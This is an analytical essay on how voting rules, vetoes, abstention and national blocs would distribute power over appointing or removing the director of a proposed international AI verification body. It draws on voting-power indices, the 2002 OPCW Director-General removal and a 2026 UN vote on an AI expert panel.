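The September draft requires ten votes to appoint or recall a director, if "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the whole council. A member has a swing when exactly nine of the other fourteen vote yes. There are 2,002 ways to choose nine members from fourteen, so each member has 2,002 swings.

The winning coalitions are those with ten or more members:

| Members voting yes | Number of coalitions |
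|---|---|
| 10 | 3,003 |
| 11 | 1,365 |
| 12 | 455 |
| 13 | 105 |
| 14 | 15 |
| 15 | 1 |
| Total | 4,944 |

Each member's power to prevent action is 2,002 ÷ 4,944, or 0.405. There are 32,768 − 4,944 = 27,824 losing coalitions, so each member's power to initiate action is 2,002 ÷ 27,824, or 0.072. The Banzhaf measure is 2,002 ÷ 16,384, or 0.122, and the chance of passage is 4,944 ÷ 32,768, or 0.151.

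The same method gives the results for other thresholds. These results are calculated from the voting rule and apply equally to the United States, China and the smallest elected member.

| Votes needed | Blocking minority | Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action | Chance of passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.122 | 0.405 | 0.072 | 0.151 |
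| 12 | 4 | 0.022 | 0.632 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.00006 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

The 0.405 means that about 40% of the coalitions able to pass a motion would fail if one particular member left. It does not mean that the United States could block 40% of the candidates it disliked. No member can block anything alone under this rule, and the United States would need five other states to vote with it.

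A member can defeat a winning coalition by leaving it only if the coalition has exactly ten members. Of the 4,944 winning coalitions, 3,003 are that size, and any given member belongs to two-thirds of them. This gives the United States and China each a power to prevent action of 0.405. That is much weaker protection than a veto, because a candidate with eleven supporters could lose any one of them and still take office.

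Raising the threshold reduces each member's ability to get a motion passed, and the proportional loss grows as the threshold rises. Raising it from eight votes to ten nearly doubles a member's power to prevent action and cuts the power to initiate it by about two-thirds. Raising it from ten to twelve increases the power to prevent action by only a little over half and cuts the power to initiate it by 84%.

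The draft does not mention renewal. The first two rows show that each member's power to prevent one is 0.405 if renewal counts as an appointment and 0.209 if it doesn't. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* addresses a similar problem. If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance or procedure, they must treat it as one of substance, with the higher threshold, unless the majority required for substantive decisions votes otherwise. An AI treaty could include a similar clause to apply the two-thirds rule to a disputed renewal.

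### If the permanent members had vetoes

The September draft gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats but no vetoes. The United States or China might insist on a veto before joining. Suppose a motion still needs ten votes, but they must include the votes of all five permanent members.

At least five of the ten elected members must now agree as well, which can happen in 638 ways. Each permanent member has a swing in all 638 winning coalitions. An elected member has a swing only when all five permanent members and exactly four of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 126 ways.

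| Measure | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Swings | 638 | 126 |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.192 | 0.004 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 0.197 |
| Power to initiate action | 0.020 | 0.004 |

With the vetoes, the chance of passage is 638 ÷ 32,768, or 0.019. This is almost the same as under a twelve-vote threshold with no vetoes, but the two rules distribute blocking power very differently. Under the twelve-vote threshold, every member has a power to prevent action of 0.632. With the vetoes, the United States and China each have a power of 1, while an elected member has less than it would under a simple majority.

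The vetoes also reduce their holders' power to initiate action. The United States' power to do so falls from 0.072 under the plain ten-vote rule to 0.020, because China, Russia, Britain and France have vetoes too. A government that mainly wants to stop a hostile director might accept this loss, but one that soon needs a working inspectorate with a director in office might not.

Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, counts 848 swings for a permanent member of the actual Security Council, where nine votes are enough, and 84 for an elected one. An elected member's power to prevent action there is 84 ÷ 848, or 0.099. Asking for one more vote doubles it, to 0.197. (A reader comparing results should know that Heilman also gives an "influence" for each member, which divides the swings by 32,768. These figures are half the Banzhaf measure.)

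A voting rule can give members vetoes without an explicit veto clause. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) points out that the Security Council's rule is equivalent to a purely weighted one in which each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a resolution needs 39. The ten-vote version works the same way, with six votes for each permanent member and a threshold of 35 out of 40. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen have only 34 votes between them.

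### Why the two indices disagree about the veto

Under this rule, a permanent member has about five times the power of an elected member by the Banzhaf index and about 46 times by the Shapley–Shubik index. Both indices count the same swings, so the difference must come from how each index weights them.

The Banzhaf index counts every swing equally. Most winning coalitions are fairly small, and 252 of the 638 have exactly ten members. In each of those 252, the five elected members have swings too. The Shapley–Shubik index gives much more weight to swings in very large coalitions. When all fifteen members vote yes, each permanent member's swing has a weight of 1/15, about two thousand times the weight of a swing in a coalition of ten, which is 1/30,030.

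No elected member has a swing in a coalition of more than ten. The eleven coalitions with fourteen or fifteen members therefore add nothing to the elected members' scores, but they supply about 60% of each permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index. An elected member completes a winning coalition only if it joins tenth, after all five permanent members. In a random joining order, at least one permanent member usually joins later than tenth, so an elected member completes the coalition in only about 4% of orders.

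Which ratio is more useful depends on how much support a candidate is likely to have. If every member is as likely to vote yes as no, a permanent member's vote decides the result about five times as often as an elected member's. If every member has an 80% chance of voting yes, it does so about 75 times as often, because a single permanent member can still stop a popular candidate, while an elected member has little chance of doing so. Governments usually consult one another before nominating anyone, so the higher ratios are probably closer to the votes a council would actually hold. Under either assumption, Washington or Beijing could stop a director it opposed, because the power to prevent action is 1 for both.

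This count assumes that nobody abstains. In the Security Council, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, so it can let a resolution pass without supporting it. A rule that required all five permanent members to vote in favor would make abstention a veto. To let permanent members abstain without blocking a decision, the treaty would have to require only that none of them vote against it.

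### Two-thirds of what?

The September draft does not say what total its "two-thirds majority" is taken from. In the text on the If Anyone Builds It website, a separate clause about changes to technical definitions and safeguards refers to a majority of members "present and voting". The drafters may have deliberately left this phrase out of the rule on directors, which would make the total all fifteen members. It is equally possible that they copied the phrase with the rest of the technical clause and never considered the difference.

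The Chemical Weapons Convention clearly states which members count toward a two-thirds majority. Its Conference, where every member state has a seat, decides matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting, while its Executive Council decides them by two-thirds of "all its members".

Under the looser wording, the number of votes needed falls as more members abstain or stay away:

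| Votes cast | Votes needed in favour | Votes against that defeat the motion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

This rule is equivalent to requiring at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. Each no vote therefore cancels two yes votes, while an abstention cancels none.

Suppose nine members support a candidate, four oppose, one abstains and China has yet to vote. If the threshold is two-thirds of all fifteen members, the candidate wins only if China votes yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. If the threshold is two-thirds of the votes cast, the candidate wins if China votes yes (10 of 14) or abstains (9 of 13), and loses only if China votes no (9 of 14).

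The standard indices can't represent abstention because, as *Voting Power* (2012) notes, their inventors designed them for votes in which every member must say yes or no. Later researchers extended them to ternary voting games, in which each member can vote yes, vote no or abstain. Fifteen members can then vote in 3¹⁵ ways, about 14.3 million, and a member can be decisive by moving either from no to abstention or from abstention to yes.

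Counting these combinations requires an assumption about how often members abstain. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) explains why this is harder than choosing a probability for yes and no. Rewording a proposal as its opposite swaps the yes and no votes, which is a reason to treat them alike. Abstention has no such counterpart, and it is common in some legislatures and rare in others. It is therefore best to try several rates. Here every member attends, and those who do not abstain are equally likely to vote yes or no:

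| Chance that a member abstains | Chance of passage, two-thirds of all members | Chance of passage, two-thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 7.7% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.9% | 17.8% |

With abstention at one in three, a motion is about twenty times as likely to pass under the looser wording. A single member also matters more. Its choice between yes and no changes the result 16.2% of the time when only votes cast count, and 1.3% of the time when the total is all fifteen. (The slight fall in the last column at one in ten is a rounding effect. With fourteen votes cast, a motion still needs ten.)

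The draft requires ten members to be present for a quorum but does not require ten to vote, so two states could choose the director for all fifteen. If ten members attended and seven abstained, two votes against one would be a two-thirds majority of the votes cast.

Under a quorum rule, a member can also have more power to block a motion by leaving than by voting no. If exactly ten members attend, any one of them can end the meeting by walking out, unless the council's procedures fix the quorum at the start. Under the looser wording, four of the ten would have to vote no to defeat the motion. When all fifteen attend, it takes six members either to break the quorum by leaving or to defeat the motion by voting no.

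### The removal of a director in 2002

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has already had a dispute of this kind. In early 2002, the United States set out to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement and political bias. Bustani said he was being punished for treating all member states equally. He faced two votes a month apart, under different rules.

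| | Executive Council, March | Conference, April |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | No confidence | End the director's appointment |
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Two-thirds of | All 41 members | Votes cast |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The April figures come from the roll call in the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). The March figures come from Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), which wrongly reports that the motion carried. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002), the motion fell short of two-thirds of the council's 41 members. According to the Arms Control Association, it was a political marker and could not have removed Bustani in any case.

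The United States won a large majority of the votes cast both times, 77% in March and 87% in April, but the treatment of abstentions changed between the two votes. The council's rule worked against both sides in March. Brazil made two proposals at the same session, one challenging the council's authority to consider the motion and one for a committee to review Bustani's work, and neither won the votes of two-thirds of the members.

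Forty-eight states voted to end Bustani's appointment, which was enough to remove him although they made up only 49% of the 98 states that voted or abstained and a third of the organisation's 145 members. Shortly before the vote, his special assistant still believed that removal needed two-thirds of the whole membership, or 97 votes, and 48 would have fallen far short of that. Under the Conference's reading, 25 no votes would have defeated the 48 yes votes, so Bustani would have stayed if eighteen of the 43 abstaining states had voted no.

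The list of eligible voters was also uncertain. The report counts 113 participating states, but the roll call omits about a dozen of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention normally takes away the vote of a member that owes two years' contributions, and the Associated Press (2002) reported that some members were not eligible. Disarmament Diplomacy adds that several states reportedly paid their debts in the last days or hours before the vote. It also records claims in the Brazilian press that Washington had agreed to cover some supporters' debts, which a State Department official denied. Article III of the September draft has no rule on arrears. If one were added, a state could gain or lose votes on the council by paying or withholding other states' dues, and a voting-power index calculated from the original fifteen members would not show the change.

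The United States voted for removal, and China and Russia voted against, so this was a case of capture. Either a two-member consensus council or the version with vetoes for the permanent members would have prevented the removal. A fifteen-seat council split in roughly the same proportions would have about seven votes in favour, one against and seven abstentions. That is enough to remove a director if the rule requires two-thirds of votes cast, excluding abstentions, but three votes short if it requires two-thirds of all fifteen members.

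Replacing Bustani took longer than removing him. The Conference had asked for a recommendation for his successor by 10 June, but there were still no candidates at the end of May. His deputy ran the organisation until 25 July, when the Conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter by acclamation.

### Consensus with a vote behind it

The April vote took place in the Conference, which is supposed to decide by consensus. When members disagree, the Convention requires the chair to put off the vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement. Brazil's objection to Bustani's removal prevented consensus but delayed the vote by only a day.

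Consensus in this sense usually means that nobody objects, which is easier to achieve than fifteen yes votes. A government can let a candidate through by staying silent, without endorsing that person. This could matter to Washington and Beijing, since either might tolerate a director it could not publicly support. Scher and colleagues do not define consensus in their voting clause, so it isn't clear whether silence would be enough in their two-member council. But a proposal fails without consensus, so either country can veto it by objecting.

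When a council votes after failing to reach consensus, objectors have only as much bargaining power as their votes give them. Suppose eleven members of the fifteen-seat council support one candidate and four want another. If nothing can pass without consensus, each of the four can hold out for as long as it likes and demand concessions. If ten votes are enough after 24 hours, the eleven can wait and then approve their candidate without the four. They don't have to offer the four anything, but they may still offer something, perhaps a say in senior appointments, because a director with everyone's support would find it easier to work.

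If the council splits nine to six, the nine are one vote short of two-thirds. They need one of the six, any of whom could ask for substantial concessions in return for changing sides. The ten-vote row in the table of thresholds describes this bargaining better than the consensus row. Under the ten-vote rule, each member's power to prevent action is 0.405, even if the council announces every decision as unanimous.

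This also makes it hard to judge a voting rule from the record of formal votes. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page says that consensus has generally guided the council, although it has a two-thirds rule. A long run of unanimous decisions could mean that members agreed, or equally that the losing side counted the votes beforehand and gave way.

In the September draft, technical changes are the only decisions for which the council first seeks consensus and then votes, and a simple majority of votes cast is enough to approve them. If the same procedure applied to directors, eight members could override seven at full attendance. If twelve votes were required instead, any four members could block a decision, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone.

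Allowing a vote when consensus fails has practical advantages over requiring consensus for every decision. Forethought cites a survey in which people working at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. Staff opinion is only indirect evidence of how well these rules work, and it is little help in predicting whether a state would join without a veto. Persuading the United States and China, the two governments that an AI verification body would most need to inspect, to join on those terms could be harder than making the body effective.

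## Adding the United States and Chinese blocs

The calculations for separate states treat Britain as no more likely to vote with the United States than with China. That is a fair way to judge a voting rule in the abstract, but it leaves out the alliances that either power would worry about. The usual remedy is to merge likely partners into a bloc, whose members all vote the same way. The rule stays the same, but the calculation has fewer, larger voters, and its results depend on which states are placed in each bloc.

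### Assigning states to blocs

Nobody can observe a government's preferences directly. Scholars have generally inferred them from alliances or UN votes, as Gallop and Minhas point out in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*.

Alliances are the simpler evidence. Treaties are public, change slowly, and commit governments to serious obligations. Britain and France belong to NATO with the United States, which puts both in the US bloc. The same test would leave Russia out of the Chinese bloc, because Russia and China have no mutual-defence treaty. It also can't place the many states that are allied with neither power, and a government may promise to defend a country and still disagree with it about inspecting data centres.

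UN votes cover almost every state. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012 to place states on a single line that reflects their positions toward the US-led liberal order. A state's place on the line is called its ideal point. States with nearby ideal points should tend to vote alike, so the model estimates the ideal points that best fit the votes. It treats abstentions as a position between yes and no.

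A simpler method is to count how often two states vote the same way, but changes in the agenda can distort the count. If the Assembly voted on two resolutions about an embargo one year and ten the next, a state that always opposes the United States over the embargo would seem to have moved away from Washington, although its views hadn't changed. Bailey and colleagues use the content of the agenda to make positions comparable across years. They report that their estimates are less sensitive to changes in the agenda than earlier measures and better at separating real shifts in foreign policy from noise.

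One could form blocs from these estimates by putting the states nearest the United States in its bloc and those nearest China in the other, and leaving the middle of the line unaligned. The cut-off points are arbitrary, so several are worth trying. A bigger problem is that the line summarises all of the Assembly's votes, and very few of them concern AI. A government could be close to the United States on most questions and still object to an American candidate for director.

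Other records can fill some of the gaps. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) uses lists of the states that sponsor resolutions, which reveal support even when a resolution passes without a vote. Bailey, Lee and Voeten used speeches in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* because the Security Council has few contested votes. An AI council that settled most questions by consensus would also have few contested votes.

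Some states may not belong in either bloc. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", countries with enough technical capacity and diplomatic room to deal with both powers. Their strategies include delaying commitments and "selective alignment", siding with one power on only some questions. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, so an alliance test would put it in the US bloc, but Tran's analysis suggests leaving it unaligned. Tran also thinks that staying non-aligned has become harder because states now depend on both powers for trade, technology and finance. These calculations therefore treat a member as unaligned if its vote is hard to predict, even if it is under pressure.

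### The vote on the UN's AI panel

Votes about AI itself ought to be the best guide. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted on whether to appoint 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which writes an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks. The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and a related series of meetings a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

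The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Every US ally in NATO or Asia that voted for or against the list therefore sided with the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries whose speaker regretted that there had been a vote. The European Union, speaking also for Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and several others, welcomed the panel, and Britain spoke in support too.

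This is a strong reason not to assume that allies will follow Washington on AI. If the same thing happened in a fifteen-seat council, the United States would have one vote against a candidate instead of five, and would need five more votes to block the appointment instead of one.

The vote is weaker evidence of how states would vote on a director. The panel reviews research and can't inspect data centres, so an ally could support it without exposing its own companies or annoying Washington much. Governments might follow their larger partner more closely when choosing someone with real powers, or they might care more about having their own say. Also, 72 of the UN's 193 member states cast no recorded vote, for reasons that could range from quiet disapproval to a delegate being absent.

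Ukraine's abstention shows how easily a vote can mislead someone sorting states into blocs. Ukraine supported the panel and was among the countries for which the EU spoke. It abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, an objection unrelated to the American one. A simple count would still place Ukraine halfway between Washington and the majority.

No single source can settle which states belong to a bloc. A reasonable procedure is to start with alliances, compare the result with ideal points and any votes on AI, and leave a state unaligned where the evidence conflicts. Anyone using the results should then change the doubtful assignments and check how much each bloc's voting power changes.

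### A council of five, four and six

Suppose the fifteen-seat council has a US bloc of five (the United States, Britain, France and two elected members), a Chinese bloc of four (China, Russia and two elected members) and six unaligned members. This split is illustrative. Appointing or removing a director still takes ten votes.

There are now eight voters, the two blocs and the six unaligned members, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible coalitions instead of 32,768. Sorting them by how the blocs vote gives four cases:

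| US bloc | Chinese bloc | Unaligned votes needed | Winning coalitions | Chance of passage if unaligned members vote at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 of 6 | 63 | 98.4% |
| Yes | No | 5 of 6 | 7 | 10.9% |
| No | Yes | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1.6% |
| No | No | Impossible | 0 | 0% |

Of the 256 coalitions, 71 win. The US bloc is in 70 of them and not in the other one, so it has 70 − 1 = 69 swings. The Chinese bloc is in 64 and not in the other seven, so it has 64 − 7 = 57 swings.

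An unaligned member has seven swings. One occurs when both blocs vote yes and the other five unaligned members vote no. Five occur when the US bloc votes yes, the Chinese bloc votes no, and exactly four of the other five unaligned members vote yes. The last occurs when the Chinese bloc votes yes, the US bloc votes no, and all five other unaligned members vote yes.

| Measure | US bloc | Chinese bloc | Each unaligned member |
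|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 69 | 57 | 7 |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.539 | 0.445 | 0.055 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.411 | 0.268 | 0.054 |
| Power to prevent action | 0.972 | 0.803 | 0.099 |
| Power to initiate action | 0.373 | 0.308 | 0.038 |

The chance of passage is 71/256, or 0.277, compared with 0.151 when all fifteen states vote separately. It is higher because the states in each bloc all vote the same way, which makes very large and very small totals more common.

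Neither bloc has a veto, although the US bloc comes close. Blocking a motion takes six votes, so the US bloc needs only one unaligned member to join it and the Chinese bloc needs two. If the US bloc opposes a candidate whom the Chinese bloc supports, the candidate needs the votes of all six unaligned members, which happens one time in 64 if they vote at random. If the Chinese bloc opposes a candidate whom the US bloc supports, the candidate needs at least five of the six, which happens seven times in 64.

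These last two figures are the powers' chances of capture. The US bloc has only one more vote than the Chinese bloc, but its chance is seven times as high. Both chances are low but would rise if one power could put enough pressure on the unaligned members.

Each unaligned member's power to prevent action falls to 0.099, from the 0.405 that every state had when all fifteen voted separately. When the blocs agree on a candidate, any one of the six unaligned members can supply the missing vote, so none of them can demand much in return. When the blocs disagree, the US bloc needs five of them and the Chinese bloc needs all six, so each can bargain much harder. An unaligned government that wants influence over the choice of director therefore has a reason to hope the two powers disagree.

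The Shapley–Shubik index ranks the voters in the same order as the Banzhaf index but puts the Chinese bloc further behind the US bloc. The US and Chinese blocs score 0.411 and 0.339 on the Banzhaf index, and 0.411 and 0.268 on the Shapley–Shubik index. Most of the Chinese bloc's swings occur in coalitions of four or five of the eight voters, which the Shapley–Shubik index weights least. The US bloc has more of its swings in large coalitions, including all six that it forms with the Chinese bloc and five unaligned members, who are one vote short without it.

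### When one seat changes hands

Now suppose a state friendly to the United States wins a seat from an unaligned member. The US bloc then has six votes, the Chinese bloc still has four, and five members are unaligned. Of the 128 possible coalitions, 38 win. Both blocs vote yes in 32 of these. In the other six, the US bloc and at least four unaligned members vote yes, and the Chinese bloc votes no.

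| Measure | US bloc | Chinese bloc | Each unaligned member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 38 | 26 | 4 |
| Banzhaf measure | 0.594 | 0.406 | 0.063 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.571 | 0.238 | 0.038 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 0.684 | 0.105 |
| Power to initiate action | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.044 |

The US bloc gains a veto, because the other nine members can't reach ten votes without it, so the Chinese bloc can no longer install a director over American opposition. The Chinese bloc keeps its four votes, but its power to prevent action falls from 0.803 to 0.684. A candidate backed by the US bloc and opposed by the Chinese bloc now needs only four of the five unaligned members, and would win their support 18.8% of the time if they voted at random.

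The two blocs also have ten votes between them, so together they can appoint or remove a director even if all five unaligned members object. Most of those five couldn't check the director's findings themselves, so they might reasonably fear a director who owed the job entirely to the two states with the most to hide.

When the United States and China agree, this council behaves like the two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues. When they disagree, China would have a veto on the two-member council but has none here. A Chinese government choosing only between these two designs might therefore prefer the two-member council to the 6–4–5 council.

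One seat could easily change hands in a year. Under the September draft, half of the ten elected seats come up for election each year, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. All ten come up within two years of a director's appointment, and twice before the end of a four-year term. A power that narrowly failed to block a director could wait for a friendlier council and then try to remove the director.

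It is therefore a mistake to calculate power for one council and treat the result as a property of the rule. The next table gives several councils, with the unaligned members again voting at random:

| Seats (US bloc, Chinese bloc, unaligned) | US bloc's power to prevent action | Chinese bloc's power to prevent action | Chance of US capture | Chance of Chinese capture | Unaligned votes needed if both blocs agree |
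|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 10 | 0.869 | 0.594 | 17.2% | 5.5% | 5 |
| 4, 4, 7 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 2 |
| 5, 4, 6 | 0.972 | 0.803 | 10.9% | 1.6% | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 6, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.684 | 18.8% | 0% | 0 |
| 4, 6, 5 | 0.684 | 1 | 0% | 18.8% | 0 |

In the first row, only the permanent members have chosen sides. The US bloc has three votes there and five in the third row, but it is more likely to achieve capture in the first row because the Chinese bloc is also smaller and there are more unaligned members to win over. Adding seats to both blocs reduces the risk of capture but increases the risk that the two powers will run the body together.

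Suppose the permanent members never change sides, and each elected seat independently has a 20% chance of joining the US bloc, a 20% chance of joining the Chinese bloc and a 60% chance of being unaligned. The average council then has five US-bloc members, four Chinese-bloc members and six unaligned members, but that exact split occurs only about 9% of the time. The US bloc has a veto in 32% of councils and the Chinese bloc in 12%. In 37%, the two blocs together hold at least ten votes and need no unaligned votes.

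The 20% figures are invented, and real elections would not be independent, because the seats must represent the world's regions and governments often trade support. Even so, this crude calculation is more informative than a single row. A negotiator who saw only the 5–4–6 council would conclude that neither power had a veto, but under these assumptions the United States would have one about a third of the time.

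### What a member gains from joining a bloc

The US bloc's Banzhaf measure of 0.539 applies to the bloc as a whole, not to individual members such as Britain. Britain's influence depends on how the bloc decides its position. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) distinguishes two ways a bloc might do this. In an annexation, one member takes over the others' votes and uses them for its own purposes. In an alliance, the members agree on a rule for how they will all vote.

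If Washington could simply instruct its four partners, the United States would have the whole 0.539 and the partners would have nothing. If they formed an alliance, each member's power would be:

Member's Banzhaf measure = its measure in the bloc's internal vote × the bloc's measure in the council

Britain decides the result only when it is decisive inside the bloc and the bloc is decisive in the council. The first condition depends only on how Britain's partners vote, and the second only on how members outside the bloc vote, so the two are independent and their probabilities multiply.

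Suppose the five members of the US bloc decide by simple majority. Britain is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens with probability 6/16, or 0.375. Its measure in the council is 0.375 × 0.539 = 0.202, well above the 0.122 it has when all fifteen states vote separately. If the bloc instead voted yes only when all five members agreed, Britain's internal measure would fall to 1/16 and its measure in the council to 0.034, so whether joining is worthwhile depends on the bloc's internal rule.

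Adding up the members' original power would give the wrong answer because it counts some votes more than once. For five separate states, the sum is 5 × 0.122 = 0.611, which is more than the bloc's 0.539, even though each of the five gains power by joining the bloc.

Adding separate measures can also understate a bloc's power. In the European Union's Council in 2000, the measures for Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg added up to 0.195, but as a bloc the three would have had 0.198. Felsenthal and Machover found that no rule for voting within the bloc would leave all three at least as powerful as before. Germany would need an internal measure above 1/2, the Netherlands one above 1/4 and Luxembourg one above zero, and no voting rule for three members produces that combination.

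They also proved that a bloc of two can never increase the power of both its members. In the fifteen-seat council, a bloc of the United States and Britain would have a measure of 0.244, exactly twice the 0.122 each has separately. If each needed the other's agreement, each would be decisive within the bloc half the time, and its measure would stay at 0.122. If one of them decided alone, the other would have no power. If France joined, the three could decide by majority, and each country's measure would rise to 0.184.

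Once a rival bloc forms, some of these gains disappear. The next table gives the Banzhaf measure of individual states, assuming that the US bloc decides by simple majority and that the Chinese bloc does the same, with China breaking ties:

| State | No blocs | US bloc only | Both blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of the US bloc | 0.122 | 0.233 | 0.202 |
| China | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.334 |
| Each of China's three partners | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.111 |
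| Each unaligned member | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.055 |

China gains a great deal from its bloc, while Russia and the two elected partners end up slightly worse off than if the bloc had never formed. None of the three would gain by leaving on its own. If Russia left and the other three stayed together, its measure would fall further, to 0.086. The partners would do best to demand equal votes within the bloc, so that three of the four had to agree before the bloc voted yes. Each of the four would then have a measure of 0.167.

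Equal votes would also reduce the voting power of each US bloc member, from 0.202 to 0.142. A two–two split inside the Chinese bloc would now count as a no, so that bloc would vote yes only five times in sixteen, and the US bloc would be decisive less often. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the usual figures for states outside a bloc hold only if the bloc's internal rule makes yes and no equally likely. The figures for the 5–4–6 council rely on the same assumption about both blocs.

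*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) suggests that blocs tend to provoke other blocs. In its example, a committee of nine decides by simple majority, and each member starts with a voting power of 0.273. If three members form a bloc, their voting power rises to 0.391 each, and that of the other six falls to 0.156 each. Those six can then gain by forming two more blocs of three, but this leaves all nine members with 0.250, less than they had at the start.

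The fifteen-seat council only partly follows this pattern. Under simple majority rule, any bloc lowers the members' average power. Under the ten-vote rule, the first bloc raises the average from 0.122 to 0.160 and very slightly increases the power of the states outside it. This is because states voting separately by coin toss seldom reach ten votes, and a bloc that casts five votes together makes close results more common. The unaligned members lose power only when the second bloc is added.

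A bloc can also grow too large to serve its members well. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) models a legislature of 100 members that decides by simple majority, both in the chamber and inside each bloc. As a bloc grows, it wins more often, but each member has less say in how it votes. A single bloc serves its members best at a size of 13, which gives each of them a voting power of 0.188, compared with about 0.08 if there are no blocs. If a rival bloc has 20 members, the best size rises to 31 and each member's voting power falls to 0.136.

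When both blocs are very large, legislators outside them can have more power than legislators inside them. With one bloc of 40 and another almost as big, an independent can still decide the outcome, while a member of the larger bloc shares control of its vote with 39 others. Leech and Leech found that two equal blocs have no incentive to grow or shrink when each has 33 members, but this balance is unstable. If one bloc becomes slightly larger, it offers its members more power, so legislators have a reason to join it and leave the other.

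The best bloc size also depends on the threshold. For simple majority rule, Gelman puts it at roughly 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, which is between five and six for a council of fifteen. Under the ten-vote, or two-thirds, rule, with a single bloc deciding by majority, the best size is nine. Each member then has a measure of 0.269, because the bloc needs only one outside vote to reach ten. The United States and China therefore have a stronger reason to recruit under a two-thirds rule than under a simple majority.

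All these gains assume that members form their views independently, which is least likely to be true of close allies. If Britain agrees with the United States about nearly every candidate, the two will vote together without a bloc, and Britain gains little from promising to do so. A promise matters most when they disagree, and then the ally on the losing side must vote against its own preference. The panel vote suggests that on AI, at least in 2026, American allies had made no such promise or did not feel bound by one.

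### Small blocs in a large assembly

The Conference, a much larger body in which each treaty member has one vote, fills the ten elected seats. It would have 193 votes if every UN member joined. The draft doesn't say what majority these elections need, and that choice would greatly affect how much a small bloc could influence them.

Penrose also studied this problem, imagining a "resolute" bloc that always votes together in an assembly where everyone else votes at random. If n members vote at random, the yes and no votes largely cancel out, and one side typically leads by about √n votes. A resolute bloc of √n members can outweigh a typical lead. It wins about 84% of the time, and a bloc twice that size wins about 98% of the time.

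For 193 states, the square root is about 14. The next table gives the chance that a motion passes when a resolute bloc supports it and all the other states vote yes or no by coin toss:

| States in the resolute bloc | Simple majority (97 votes) | Two-thirds of all members (129 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Less than 0.001% |
| 14 | 85% | Less than 0.01% |
| 28 | 99% | About 0.2% |
| 65 | Over 99.9% | 54% |
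| 75 | Over 99.9% | 84% |

Under a simple-majority rule, a bloc of 14 needs 83 of the other 179 votes. It gets 89.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √179 ÷ 2, or 6.7. Because 83 is about one standard deviation below the average, the bloc usually gets the votes it needs. Under the two-thirds rule, it needs 115, which is nearly four standard deviations above the average.

Under the two-thirds rule, the small bloc loses its ability to pass a motion but keeps considerable power to stop one. This power is hard to see when votes are modelled as coin tosses, because hardly any motion passes anyway. If each state instead has a 70% chance of supporting a motion, the motion gets two-thirds of all 193 votes about 85% of the time without a bloc, but only about 30% of the time if 14 states are certain to oppose it.

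Penrose's result is weakest when there are two powers rather than one. Against a rival bloc of 14, the first bloc's chance of winning under simple majority rule returns to 50%, and the undecided states determine the outcome. The result also requires the rest of the assembly to be fairly evenly divided. When the UN voted on the list for its AI panel, 117 states voted in favor and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. If 14 of the supporters had switched sides, the list would still have passed by 103 votes to 16.

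## Double-majority rules

A double-majority rule requires a motion to pass two tests. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, counts states in one test and their populations in the other. An AI verification body could count all fifteen council members in one test and a smaller group of them in the other. Whoever controls that smaller group may gain a veto, even if the treaty doesn't mention one.

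### Three of the five permanent members

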